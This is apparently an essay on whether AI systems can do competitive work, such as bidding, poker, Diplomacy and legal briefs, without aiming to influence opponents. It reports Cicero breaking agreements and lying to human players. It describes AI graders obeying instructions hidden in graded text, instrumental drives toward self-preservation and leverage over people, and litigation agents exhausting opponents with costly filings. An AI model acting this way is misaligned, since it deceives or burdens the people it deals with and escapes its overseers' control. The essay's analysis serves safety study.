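# Tasks whose value depends on how opponents respond, and whether an AI can do them without aiming at the opponents

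## Goals about outputs, goals about the world, and why opponents matter

The value of much professional work depends on how other people respond to it. An opposing lawyer will answer a brief, a buyer may walk away from an offer, and a competitor can undercut a shop's new price the same afternoon. Game theorists call such people strategic actors, meaning that they have their own aims and choose partly based on what others do. Work has response-dependent value when the user's gain from it depends on what strategic actors do after encountering it.

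Work of this kind poses a problem for AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Suppose a client asks an AI for the best possible brief. The developer could have trained the AI on judgements of the document, such as whether it states the law correctly and argues clearly, or on whether clients won. Training on wins rewards any text that helps clients win, including text that influences the judge or the other side in ways nobody intended. Training on judgements of the document avoids that, but it may miss what the client is paying for. The question of whether an AI can do competitive work well without aiming at the opponents grew out of an older dispute about whether a powerful AI has to be an agent.

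### Tools and agents

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued for what he called tool AI. He was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and he was explaining why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence. One of his objections was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, change the settings or ignore it. The program doesn't maximize any quantity that rises when the driver follows its route, so Karnofsky saw no reason for it to trick anyone.

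He also illustrated the difference with two programs, each with two steps. Both start by calculating, from an existing data set D, which action A would maximise some parameter P. The agent then carries out A, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions score well. Programmers can choose the tool's version wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution, which Karnofsky thought was possible in nearly all modern software. His examples include programs for contests, such as the chess engine Rybka and Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson could just as easily have displayed its candidate answers with a score for each.

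The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that agents would outperform tools both economically and in intelligence. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading firm's decisions, a better algorithm can at most double the firm's speed, and a rival with no overseer will trade first. An agent can also become more intelligent by choosing which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to keep computing. The Go program AlphaGo began by learning to predict human moves, but it went from professional to superhuman strength only by playing against itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can match any tool, because it can always decline to act, and can do better where acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. It covers only performance, so it does not show whether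 the extra performance is worth the extra danger.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a third possibility, called comprehensive AI services, in which many systems each perform a bounded task, including developing new services, and no single agent is in charge. Drexler's standard example is language translation. A translation system benefits from wide knowledge of the world, but its task is only to produce the translated text.

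Drexler is more exact than Karnofsky about advice. Advice that a client rejects produces nothing, so a system that optimises its advice for results will also optimise it for acceptance, which gives it a reason to manipulate the client. He proposes optimising for the result *conditional on* acceptance instead. The client follows advice a with probability p(a), and V(a) is the expected result if she does. If rejected advice counts as zero, optimising for results maximises p(a)·V(a), while Drexler's proposal maximises V(a) alone. In a hypothetical case, a sound plan is worth 10 and has a 50 per cent chance of acceptance, while a weaker plan is worth 8 but has a 90 per cent chance because it is worded flatteringly. A system that optimises for results scores the plans 5 and 7.2 and chooses the weaker one. Under Drexler's proposal it chooses the sound plan, and flattery cannot change that choice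 because V(a) does not depend on p(a).

### What a goal is about

The tool and the agent in Karnofsky's scheme differ only in their second step. For competitive work the first step matters more, because P, the quantity being optimized, can be anything. If P is the length of a route, the calculation is about roads, but if P is the probability that the other side settles, the calculation is already a search for words that will influence the other side, even if a person reads the letter, approves it and sends it.

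This suggests a narrower distinction than the one between tools and agents. An output-directed objective scores a product only by its own features, while a world-directed objective scores it by what happens in the world after its release. "Translate this contract accurately" is output-directed, and "get this contract signed" is world-directed.

The distinction between goals about outputs and goals about the world matters for safety. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarises the argument that very different final goals tend to make the same intermediate goals useful, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. A capable system whose goal is a signed contract could gain from reading the signer's correspondence, having some hold over the signer, or making sure nobody switches it off before the signing. None of this makes a translation more accurate, and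 power over people can't help raise the translation's score, because nothing that happens after release can raise it.

That is a reason to expect less trouble from goals about texts, but not a guarantee. Somebody has to assess accuracy, and if the score is a human grader's approval, that approval is an event in the world, which a text can earn by fooling the grader. A hard enough task can also make resources useful. A system trying to prove a famous conjecture might do better with more computers, if its goal is to have the proof by any available means. It might instead have the tamer goal of looking for the proof with the machines it has. If the system never had the chance to seize a computer during training, both goals would be rewarded equally, so the developer could not tell from the rewards which one the system had learned.

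Outputs may not reveal it either. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, a post on an AI safety forum, compares two programs for noughts and crosses. One searches through the possible continuations for the move with the best guaranteed result, and the other looks up its move in a table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly after the change, while the one using the table loses to almost anyone. Two AI systems could likewise write the same brief, word for word, and behave differently only when a new and improper way to win became available.

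The scoring rule used in training is better evidence of whether a system has goals, though small changes to the rule can change the answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" as a safer path, counts a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but not a classifier whose training rewards only accurate probabilities. According to the paper, however, the classifier does have a preference if the developer gives one class twice the weight of another.

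### Why opponents make the distinction hard to keep

A bilingual reader can grade a translation by reading it, but the quality of a bid depends on what others bid. A bid of $50 is excellent if the highest rival bid is $49, wasteful if it is $10, and useless if it is $51. An output-directed score could measure whether the bidder filled in the form correctly, but not what she cares about, which is winning without overpaying.

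Competitive work may not need a world-directed objective, because "taking the opponent into account" can mean three different things. It can mean modelling the opponent, which is predicting how they will behave, being scored on the opponent's response, or influencing the opponent, which is choosing an output because it changes what they do. An ordinary auction shows how one can happen without the others.

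A collector would pay up to $100 for a cabinet, and she has one rival. They each submit a sealed bid, and the higher bidder wins and pays the amount they bid. Suppose the collector thinks the rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. A bid of b then wins with probability b/100 and leaves her a gain of 100 − b, so her expected gain is b(100 − b)/100. Her best bid is $50, with an expected gain of $25; a bid of $40 or $60 would have an expected gain of $24. Her prediction of the rival's bid determined her own, but she did not influence his, because he wrote it without seeing hers.

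Now suppose they bid aloud and the rival would stay in until $80. If the collector raises in small steps, she wins at about $80 and gains $20. If she instead jumps to $60 early on, then with probability q the rival is scared into dropping out and she gains $40. Otherwise the bidding climbs to $80 as before. Her expected gain from jumping is 20 + 20q dollars. The extra 20q comes entirely from the change in the rival's behaviour, and if she jumps in order to get it, she is influencing him.

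Scoring can select for influence on rivals even when no one predicts anything. Suppose a programmer runs two simple bidding programs through several hundred open auctions and keeps the more profitable one. One program raises its bids in small steps and the other jumps, and neither contains any representation of a rival. If jumps scare rivals off, the jumping program survives because of that effect. It influences rivals without modelling them, whereas the sealed bid involved modelling rivals without influencing them.

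*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) repeats a definition under which a system is an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its decisions had different effects than it had assumed. In the saleroom, we could apply this test by telling the bidder that her rival can't hear the bids. A collector who jumped to frighten him will return to small raises, but the program will keep jumping because its jumps never depended on a belief about how they affect him. The test therefore detects influence that a system reasons its way to but misses influence that selection has built into its habits.

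The auction also shows that conditional advice is an incomplete remedy. Drexler's argument works for the client, but in a contest V(a) also depends on the rival. It is the average of the client's results over the rival's possible responses, each weighted by its probability *given a*. An adviser that optimised V(a) would gain nothing by manipulating the collector, but it would still tell her to jump to $60. To remove the incentive to influence the rival as well, its designers would have to make it treat the rival's behaviour as fixed, and the collector would then forgo the 20q.

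### Four places where an outcome can enter

Whether an AI "pursues results" is too coarse a question to answer for a whole system at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues for distinguishing the training criterion, the instruction at deployment and the objective that describes the system's behaviour in use, because training a system with reward does not establish that it maximises that reward afterwards. For contests, it helps to consider separately each point at which an outcome can shape what the system produces or does.

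A user may request an outcome or only an output. For example, a collector may ask for "the cabinet, as cheaply as possible", or she may ask only for a bid of $50 on the auction house's form.

The training reward is another. A developer may reward outputs for the results they produce, such as profits in earlier auctions (outcome-based training), or for the grades experienced dealers give them. A model that was rewarded for profits may bring the habits it learned to a job whose instructions mention only the form.

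Selecting among candidate outputs can also direct a system toward an outcome. For example, a language model with no outcome-based training might draft twenty opening bids with covering notes, without regard to their results, and a second program might then choose the one it predicts will bring the best result.

Last comes action after release. The system may stay in the saleroom, listen to the rival and answer him bid by bid.

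These can vary separately, so a remedy for one often doesn't affect the others. Karnofsky's tool rules out only the last. If P is expected profit, the first step of his program still selects by outcome. A ban on outcome-based training does not stop a user from asking for a win. One can also lead to the next. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool AI asked to find the best plan within its controller's resources, and observes that the AI is itself an unusually effective resource, so the best plan may be to let it run things. In the saleroom, that would be a selection step that recommends action after release.

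A tool can affect the world without exerting influence in the sense used here. Gwern points out that countless drivers follow routes from Google Maps, which changes traffic and can make it worse. This is a sound objection to the view that tools leave the world unchanged, but the effect on traffic counts as influence only if somebody or something picked the routes for their effect on other drivers.

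### What each side claims about competition

Those who expect agents to win give different reasons. Gwern argues that free markets and armed forces will penalise a lack of agency, because people want the profit itself and have little use for excellent advice on which stock to buy for the next few microseconds. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that there is demand for agents. It also argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that engineers cannot get docile tools just by wishing for them. A commenter on *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes an arms race in which some people build goal-directed agents because such agents are useful, and the most obvious way for everyone else to compete or defend themselves is to build their own.

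On the other side, Karnofsky holds that scoring possible actions and executing one of them are separate steps, and that a race for power does not change this. In his view, programmers who unleash an agent to get ahead would be disregarding ordinary caution, and he would use security measures against them. Drexler concedes more. He expects that in fast, "tactical" contests, such as missile guidance and financial trading, the need for speed will push people to hand control to AI. He thinks people have time to choose in strategic decisions, and that a system able to make excellent decisions could equally well suggest excellent options. He also grants that where developers compete for users, the market may favour seductive advice over helpful advice. A second commenter on the forum post doubts that the arms race is forced, since systems without strong goals might defend well against goal-directed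 ones, especially if they arrive first.

Karnofsky's expectation that general AI would by default look like a tool has not held up well. AI companies are building agents, largely for the commercial reasons Gwern gave. But Karnofsky also claimed that prediction and drafting *can* be separated from the pursuit of a win, and sales of agents cannot refute that. The trading example does not refute it either. That example depends on speed, so it concerns action after release and has little relevance to a brief that a lawyer has three weeks to write.

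For slower work, the disagreement is over how much worse a product is if nobody and nothing chose it for its effect on the opponent. The loss was zero in the sealed auction and 20q in the open one, which could be small or large depending on how easily the rival is scared off. Such losses are easiest to measure in games. In some games, including poker, a program can find very strong strategies without a model of the particular opponent it faces.

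## Poker and Diplomacy: when the best play can be found without a model of the opponent

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a best result that a player can guarantee, and in principle she can calculate it from the rules alone. Two-player poker therefore has a standard of good play that does not depend on who the opponent is, while a lawsuit or a price war does not.

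### The minimax theorem

Let x be the first player's mixed strategy, meaning a probability for each thing she could do, and let y be the second player's. If u(x, y) is what she wins on average, von Neumann's minimax theorem states that

max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v.

On the left-hand side, she announces her probabilities first and he picks the reply that is worst for her. The most she can guarantee herself on average is v, the value of the game. On the right-hand side, he announces first, and v is the lowest average he can hold her to. The theorem shows that the two sides are equal, so announcing second gives no advantage. She has a strategy that wins at least v on average against anyone, and no strategy can guarantee her more, because he has one that holds her to at most v.

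Those two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. If the players take turns in each seat, v averages out to zero. An equilibrium player then can't lose on average whatever the opponent does, as Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. Exploitability is the extra amount a strategy would lose, compared with equilibrium play, against the opponent best suited to beat it.

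The calculation considers everything an opponent could do, through min_y, but doesn't predict what any opponent will do. A programmer who scores strategies by exploitability uses an output-directed objective, because the score depends only on the strategy and the rules.

### What it costs to exploit a habit

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move at random a third of the time. It scores 0 on average against every opponent, including bad ones. Suppose an opponent plays rock 50 per cent of the time, and paper and scissors 25 per cent each. The equilibrium strategy still averages 0, while always playing paper averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round. But if the opponent switches to always playing scissors, always playing paper loses 1 point a round.

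She could compromise by playing paper with probability p and mixing equally the rest of the time. This gains 0.25p if the opponent keeps to the habit and risks losing p if the opponent switches. The risk is four times the gain at every value of p, so the compromise is better than always mixing equally only if she is more than 80 per cent sure that the habit will last, and in that case she should play paper every time.

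*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposed a cleverer compromise, called a restricted Nash response. As *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines it, the player assumes that with some probability w her opponent follows a fixed, predicted strategy, and that otherwise he plays rationally and knows what she assumes. She then finds an equilibrium of this altered game.

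In the rock-paper-scissors example, the answer depends on w. Below two thirds, she should mix equally, and above eight ninths she should always play paper. In between, she should play rock a third of the time, paper two thirds of the time, and scissors never. For the same worst case, this earns twice as much as the simple compromise:

| Strategy | Average against the habit | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
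| Equal mixing | 0 | 0 |
| Paper with probability 1/3, otherwise equal mixing | 0.083 | −0.333 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.167 | −0.333 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The simple compromise plays scissors in some rounds, which loses to rock, the opponent's favourite move. The restricted Nash response plays rock in those rounds instead, which beats the scissors he would switch to.

The same pattern appears in two-player Texas hold'em, where Johanson and colleagues found that their strategies still exploited a suspected tendency and were much more robust than best responses, the strategies that do best against one way of playing. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) extended the approach to cases where the player has seen few hands and may have misread the opponent. A graph in Johanson's slides for that work shows gain and risk rising in proportion under simple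 mixing, as they do in rock-paper-scissors, and a much better trade-off under restricted Nash responses. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes the method differently: the player limits her worst-case loss and picks the strategy within that limit that does best against the predicted opponent.

Safe exploitation is stricter. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines it as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing oneself the value of the game. According to *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) studied repeated games in which the player has an explicit safety allowance, based partly on the history of the match. Roughly, she can risk what the opponent's mistakes have already given her. If equilibrium play has gained her three chips on average from his errors, she can risk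 three chips on a guess about his habits and still do no worse than the value of the game. Rock-paper-scissors never provides such an allowance, because playing the three moves with equal probability gains nothing from an opponent's errors.

Jeary and Turrini report that safe exploitation has worked in small games. It usually requires a known equilibrium, but programs have only approximate equilibria for no-limit poker. Jeary and Turrini propose guaranteeing the worst-case payoff of the approximate strategy instead. This is a weaker guarantee, but a real program can meet it.

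Playing without a model of the opponent also has a disadvantage, which grows the worse the opponent plays. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, observe that programs which approximate an equilibrium tend to beat weak opponents by only a small margin.

Exploiting a habit does not by itself involve influencing anyone. The player who always chooses paper would be happy for her opponent to keep playing as he does. In a long match, however, she might try to influence him by playing paper less often, to keep him from noticing and changing how he plays.

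### Libratus

*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) applied equilibrium methods to two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The game has about 10^161 decision points, so the program, Libratus, first solved a smaller version that treats similar hands and similar bets as identical. It learned through self-play, by playing against copies of itself. At each decision, the algorithm calculated how much better or worse each action would have done than the current strategy and added the difference to a running total, called the action's regret. It then chose actions with higher regret more often. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the strategies used during self-play approaches an equilibrium.

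During a match, Libratus recalculated the later part of each hand in finer detail, looking for improvements that would leave the opponent no better off whatever strategy he used. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in this form of poker, for a prize pool of $200,000. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds a hand (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet) and finished ahead of each professional.

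Libratus mostly didn't try to exploit the professionals' mistakes, because doing so would have opened it to exploitation. It did use their play to decide which bet sizes to study next. Each night it picked first-round sizes that they used often and that were far from those it had already studied, and calculated responses meant to work against anyone. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge a partial exception: some of these calculations assumed that the opponent would use only the new bet size, an assumption they call riskier and even exploitative. Libratus used those results only if the opponent did use that size most of the time.

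A player can influence her opponent without having a model of him, as bluffing shows. Suppose the pot holds $100, and a player who can either bet $100 or not bet has an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless one otherwise. If she bets only her good hands, an opponent who knows this will always fold, and she averages $50. In equilibrium she also bets half of her worthless hands, so one bet in three is a bluff. The opponent must then risk $100 to call, for a one-in-three chance of winning $200. This makes calling and folding equally good for him, and in equilibrium he calls half the time. She averages $150 from a good hand and breaks even on a bad one, for an overall average of $75. The extra $25 comes from calls he would not make if she never bluffed.

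A program can learn to bluff through self-play, because the regret it calculates for a bluff depends on how a copy of the program responds. Equilibrium training can therefore teach a program to influence opponents in general without predicting what the one at the table will do. This does little harm in poker, where the program can influence people only by betting, checking or folding.

### More than two players, or something to share

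The minimax guarantee depends on having exactly two players with opposed interests. Suppose two friends have lost each other in a city, and each must decide whether to wait at the station or the museum. Both score 1 if they choose the same place and 0 if they don't. Both waiting at the station is an equilibrium, and so is both waiting at the museum. If one friend follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, they both score 0 even though each computed an equilibrium correctly.

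She can guarantee herself an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin. If she can predict where this friend will go, she gets 1, but she can't work that out from the rules alone. Texting him "I'm going to the station" would also raise her score to 1 if he believed it, by changing where he goes. In this game, influencing him is just cooperation, and he benefits as much as she does.

Adding players can cause the same trouble even without common interests. Brown and Sandholm (2019) give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and players who each choose one independently are unlikely to end up evenly spaced. This can't happen in two-player zero-sum games, because if each player independently chooses an equilibrium and plays their part of it,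 the two strategies still form an equilibrium.

Brown and Sandholm nevertheless built a program, Pluribus, for six-player no-limit hold'em, where neither the training method nor the equilibrium comes with the two-player guarantee. They trained it by self-play, starting from random play and using no human games. Computing its basic strategy took eight days on one 64-core server, which they estimated would cost about $144 to rent. During play, Pluribus searched for improvements to that strategy. The search allowed for each player continuing with the basic strategy or with a version of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. Pluribus did not adapt its strategy to its opponents' tendencies.

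Five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13, played 10,000 hands against one copy of Pluribus. After a correction for luck, Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds a hand, with a standard error of 0.025. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands at a table with five copies, and Pluribus beat them by an average of 0.032 big blinds a hand, with a standard error of 0.015. Both margins are less certain than Libratus's, but they were statistically significant on the one-tailed test Brown and Sandholm used.

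Pluribus shows that an AI can play well without a guarantee. Later work on the board game Diplomacy raised the possibility that this is because poker gives players few chances to cooperate. Diplomacy players nearly always need allies.

### Diplomacy without messages

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Everyone gives orders at the same time. One player's unit can support another's attack, but the support counts only if the two orders match. Players normally negotiate before each turn, but researchers also use a "no-press" version without messages.

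Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program, DORA, entirely by self-play. Because a player can have more than 10^20 possible actions on a turn, DORA generated a manageable set, approximated an equilibrium among them and used the result to improve its estimates of how good positions were. It also searched for better orders by making small changes to promising ones. DORA averaged 78 per cent against top human players over 26 games of a two-player version, France against Austria, after a correction for luck.

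A program that the researchers trained solely to exploit DORA still won about 86 per cent of games against DORA's best version. A program can beat strong people and still be highly exploitable. Brown and Sandholm suggest a similar explanation for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, in which programs beat top players who later, with practice, learned to beat the programs.

The results were very different in the seven-player game, where players of equal strength would each average one seventh, or about 14.3 per cent. One copy of DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games, scored 11.0 per cent. One copy of SearchBot among six copies of DORA scored only 1.1 per cent. DORA played very well among its own copies, so its below-average score among copies of SearchBot wasn't simply a failure to learn the game.

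Two DORAs from separate training runs couldn't cooperate well either. Each scored between 3 and 8 per cent when it played alone among six copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play probably reached different equilibria in different runs, as if one group of friends had learned to meet at the station and another at the museum. When they instead started from a program that had learned from human games and kept its human-like move proposals, the resulting player scored 36.3 per cent among six SearchBots but only 3.2 per cent among six DORAs.

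These opponents were programs that imitated people, so the figures are only indirect evidence about human players, but they suggest that playing Diplomacy well requires knowing the group's conventions, though not necessarily each member's habits. A follow-up, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), built these conventions into training by starting self-play from a model of human play and keeping that model fixed as an anchor throughout.

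### Cicero

Full Diplomacy adds private conversations, in which promises are not binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, a Meta program that negotiated with people in ordinary English. Unlike Pluribus, Cicero predicted what the particular people in the game would do.

To predict player i, Cicero began with τ_i, its estimate of how a person would act given the board and the conversation. It then assumed that the player would choose a strategy π_i to maximise

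u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ·D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i),

where π_−i stands for everyone else's strategies. The first term is the player's own expected result. The second is a penalty for departing from typical human behaviour, with D_KL measuring the distance between the two and λ setting the size of the penalty. With a large λ, the prediction stays close to what people usually do after such a conversation. With a small λ, it moves towards what would benefit the player. A promise could therefore change Cicero's prediction, but less so if the player stood to gain by breaking it. Cicero then chose orders that were close to a best response to its predictions.

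Cicero also used its messages to serve its plans. Before writing to another player, it selected the orders it was then planning to give and, from the orders it considered likely for the recipient, the ones with the highest expected value for Cicero. A language model trained on human games then wrote candidate messages to match both sets of orders. Cicero estimated how each message would change everyone's behaviour and discarded those that made its own plan less valuable.

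Cicero thus both modelled and influenced its opponents. It influenced them through its choice of what to ask for and which draft messages to send. Its language model had learned to imitate human messages and was not rewarded for wins, so a ban on outcome-based training for that model alone would not have removed the influence.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022 against 82 people who had not been told that a program was in their game. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, against 12.4 per cent for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game.

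Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *AI Deception*, a 2023 survey, disputes this and accuses Cicero of premeditated deception, broken agreements and outright lies. In one game, Cicero broke an agreement by attacking Russia. *AI Deception* also objects to a message that implied Cicero had a girlfriend, which may have made its human partner more trusting.

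Cicero's design helps explain how it could break promises even though its makers tried to make it honest. It revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so a sincere promise could be out of date by the end of the turn. For later turns, the intended actions came from a model of human behaviour rather than from Cicero's own planning, so nothing ensured that a promise about next year would match what Cicero did. A filter for messages that contradicted the plan caught only 65 per cent of them in a test. It is harder to establish whether any deception was "premeditated", because that depends on the orders Cicero was planning when it made the promise, which cannot be inferred from the message alone.

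The filter that protected Cicero's plans was meant to stop it from revealing useful information to an adversary, which includes truthful warnings of an attack. Even if every message had matched Cicero's plans, the system would still have favoured less candid messages whenever candour would hurt its position. Diplomacy players expect this of one another, but a client's negotiating partner might not.

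It is less clear how much the talking contributed to Cicero's success. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirmed that Cicero can win most games but found that it had not mastered persuasion. Cicero modelled the effect of a message only on the current turn, not on a relationship over the whole game. Some of its advantage probably came from tactics.

### Language models in strategic games since 2025

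Cicero needed a specialised planner and a large collection of Diplomacy games. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets general-purpose language models play the full game, including messages, without special training. Larger models did best, though smaller ones played adequately. One plausible reason these models avoid DORA's difficulty is that they have learned human conventions from their training text.

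Special training still helps in the version without messages. *DipLLM* (2025) reports that a language model fine-tuned for Diplomacy averaged 23.0 per cent against a pool of programs that included Cicero. The model controlled one power in each game and copies of one opposing program controlled the other six, so an equal share would again have been 14.3 per cent. No program in this comparison used search to find an equilibrium, which made the comparison even but meant that Cicero played without part of what made it strong.

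In poker, researchers disagree about how much help a language model needs. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) first trained models to imitate good play and then rewarded individual steps. The models' explanations sounded more like those of experts, but their play was still inaccurate by game-theoretic standards. The best results came from ToolPoker, a system that could call on outside tools. *SpinGPT* (2025) trains a small language model on expert play and then on hands generated by an equilibrium solver. By contrast, *PokerSkill* (2026) claims that language models can reach expert level with neither training nor solvers. If an outside solver chooses the bets, the language model doesn't need a theory of its opponent, even if it can talk fluently about one.

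Other recent work targets particular opponents. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that reads the history of earlier hands and learns to exploit weak play. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* limits how much such programs use each exploitative strategy, based on how much the strategy would lose to a best response in the original game. Calculating that loss requires a complete set of rules, from which a computer can work out the worst reply. A negotiator can't list everything the other side might say, and a shop that sets prices day after day faces rivals whose next move may depend on the shop's last price.

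## Litigation: what "write the best brief" can mean

A brief is the written argument that a lawyer files to persuade a court. The opposing lawyer answers it and a judge decides, so its value depends on two people its author doesn't control. The rules of poker define success, but a client who asks for "the best brief" hasn't said what makes one brief better than another. The request can reasonably be read in at least four ways, some of which require much more prediction than others.

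### Four readings of the request

The most modest reading is that the best brief meets a checklist of legal craft. It states the law correctly, cites authorities in the proper form, answers the obvious objections and keeps to the page limit. A system can satisfy the checklist without predicting anything about the judge or the other side, and it gains nothing by changing what they do. *BriefMe* (2025), a set of tests for AI help with briefs, scores parts of briefs in roughly this way. It uses an AI grader, with instructions based on published guides to brief-writing, to rate a piece of text from 1 (ineffective) to 5 (exemplary).

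Legal craft can be hard for an AI even when no opponent is responding. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) describes an AI model's entries in the contests that five law reviews (journals edited by law students) use to choose new members. The model scored below every successful candidate at four of the reviews and above only one at the fifth.

A client might instead mean the brief that expert readers would grade highest without knowing who wrote it. The system must then predict what these readers admire, and it gains by changing their opinion. But because they have no part in the lawsuit, the system gains nothing by affecting the judge or the opponent.

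Experts' grades can be unreliable. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal writing, notes that experts often disagree about long answers with more than one defensible solution. Even appeal judges disagree about which side has the better case, and Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, treat a dissenting opinion as a sign that competent experts disagreed on the same question. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), human-written case summaries got the lowest scores, below those of several AI models. One suggested explanation is that the human expert knew it was an exercise and kept the summaries short. Another is that the longer AI summaries had raised the evaluators' expectations.

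AI graders are cheaper, but a text can more easily score well with them for the wrong reasons. According to *SoK*, they tend to favour long answers, follow instructions hidden in the text they are grading, and reward text that an optimiser has tailored to their preferences. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared GPT-4o's grades with those of a human committee on AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam. GPT-4o gave much higher scores and mostly missed the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee found. A detailed, task-specific marking scheme improves agreement between AI and human graders the most, but it also brings this reading closer to the checklist.

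On a more demanding reading, the best brief is the one that does best against the strongest available reply. This is worst-case play, as in two-player poker, except that nobody can list every possible reply to a brief. In practice, a developer would have a second AI write the strongest reply it could, and somebody would have to judge the exchange. The AI writing the brief must predict how a very good lawyer would answer, but not how this particular opponent will. It gains nothing by exhausting the real opponent, since its brief is judged against a strong reply anyway. It could still gain by hiding a weak point where the second AI would miss it.

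Most clients probably mean the brief most likely to win before this judge and against this opposing counsel. Writing it requires predicting how those two people will respond. By that standard, anything that changes their behaviour in the client's favour also improves the brief, whether it is a sound argument, flattery or a filing the other side can't afford to answer.

### When the better brief depends on the reply

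Suppose a lawyer has two drafts. The narrow brief makes one well-supported argument, which wins 55 per cent of the time against a strong reply and 60 per cent against a weak one. The broad brief makes many arguments, some of them shaky. It wins only 40 per cent of the time against a strong reply, which exposes the shaky ones, but 75 per cent against a weak one. If s is the probability of a strong reply, the chances of winning, in per cent, are

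narrow: 55s + 60(1 − s) = 60 − 5s

broad: 40s + 75(1 − s) = 75 − 35s.

Both briefs win 57.5 per cent of the time when s, the probability of a strong reply, is 0.5. The broad brief is better only when s is lower. At 0.3, the broad brief wins 64.5 per cent of the time and the narrow brief 58.5 per cent. At 0.8, the broad brief wins 47 per cent of the time and the narrow brief 56 per cent.

A lawyer who wants the best result against the strongest reply should therefore always file the narrow brief. One who wants the best chance of winning can't choose from the drafts alone, because the better choice depends on a fact about the opponent. A wrong forecast could lead the lawyer to file the broad brief when s is really 0.8, which lowers the chance of winning by nine percentage points, or the narrow one when s is really 0.3, which lowers it by six.

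So far the lawyer has modelled the opponent without influencing them, because s is the same whichever brief she files. Now suppose the opposing firm is small and has two weeks to respond. It would manage a strong reply to the narrow brief 60 per cent of the time, but to the broad brief, which makes many arguments, only 30 per cent of the time. The narrow brief would then win 57 per cent of the time and the broad one 64.5 per cent. If the firm also managed a strong reply to the broad brief 60 per cent of the time, that brief would win only 54 per cent of the time. The broad brief is better only because it overloads the other firm. A system trained on wins could learn to write such briefs without knowing why they work.

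### Simulated lawsuits

*LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys a growing number of simulated courts in which AI advocates compete. The one most relevant to overloading an opponent contains no legal argument.

*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) models a lawsuit as a game between a plaintiff and a defendant. On each turn a player picks one of 13 moves, such as requesting documents, filing a motion, offering to settle or asking the judge for sanctions (penalties for misconduct). A file of procedural rules assigns costs and burdens and can block some moves for a time. For instance, a bankruptcy filing can suspend motions and document requests for 60 turns. The simulated judge rules partly at random. The permissive judge has a grant rate of 0.65 for motions and rarely punishes anyone, while the strict one has a rate of 0.35 and punishes more readily.

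Four kinds of player competed. The first followed simple hand-written rules. The second was the language model GPT-4o, which chose its moves directly. The third was a hybrid that learned which general tactic to adopt, and GPT-4o then chose a move that fitted the tactic. The fourth was a small neural network that learned by trial and error over 300 games against the hand-written rules. With a settlement counted as half a win, the network won 74.2 per cent of its games, the hybrid 57.1, GPT-4o 43.3 and the hand-written rules 25.4.

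Litigators would recognize some of the tactics. In one recorded game, a player repeatedly made moderate requests for documents, which raised the opponent's costs, and offered to settle between requests. Each request was procedurally valid and too modest to trigger a penalty.

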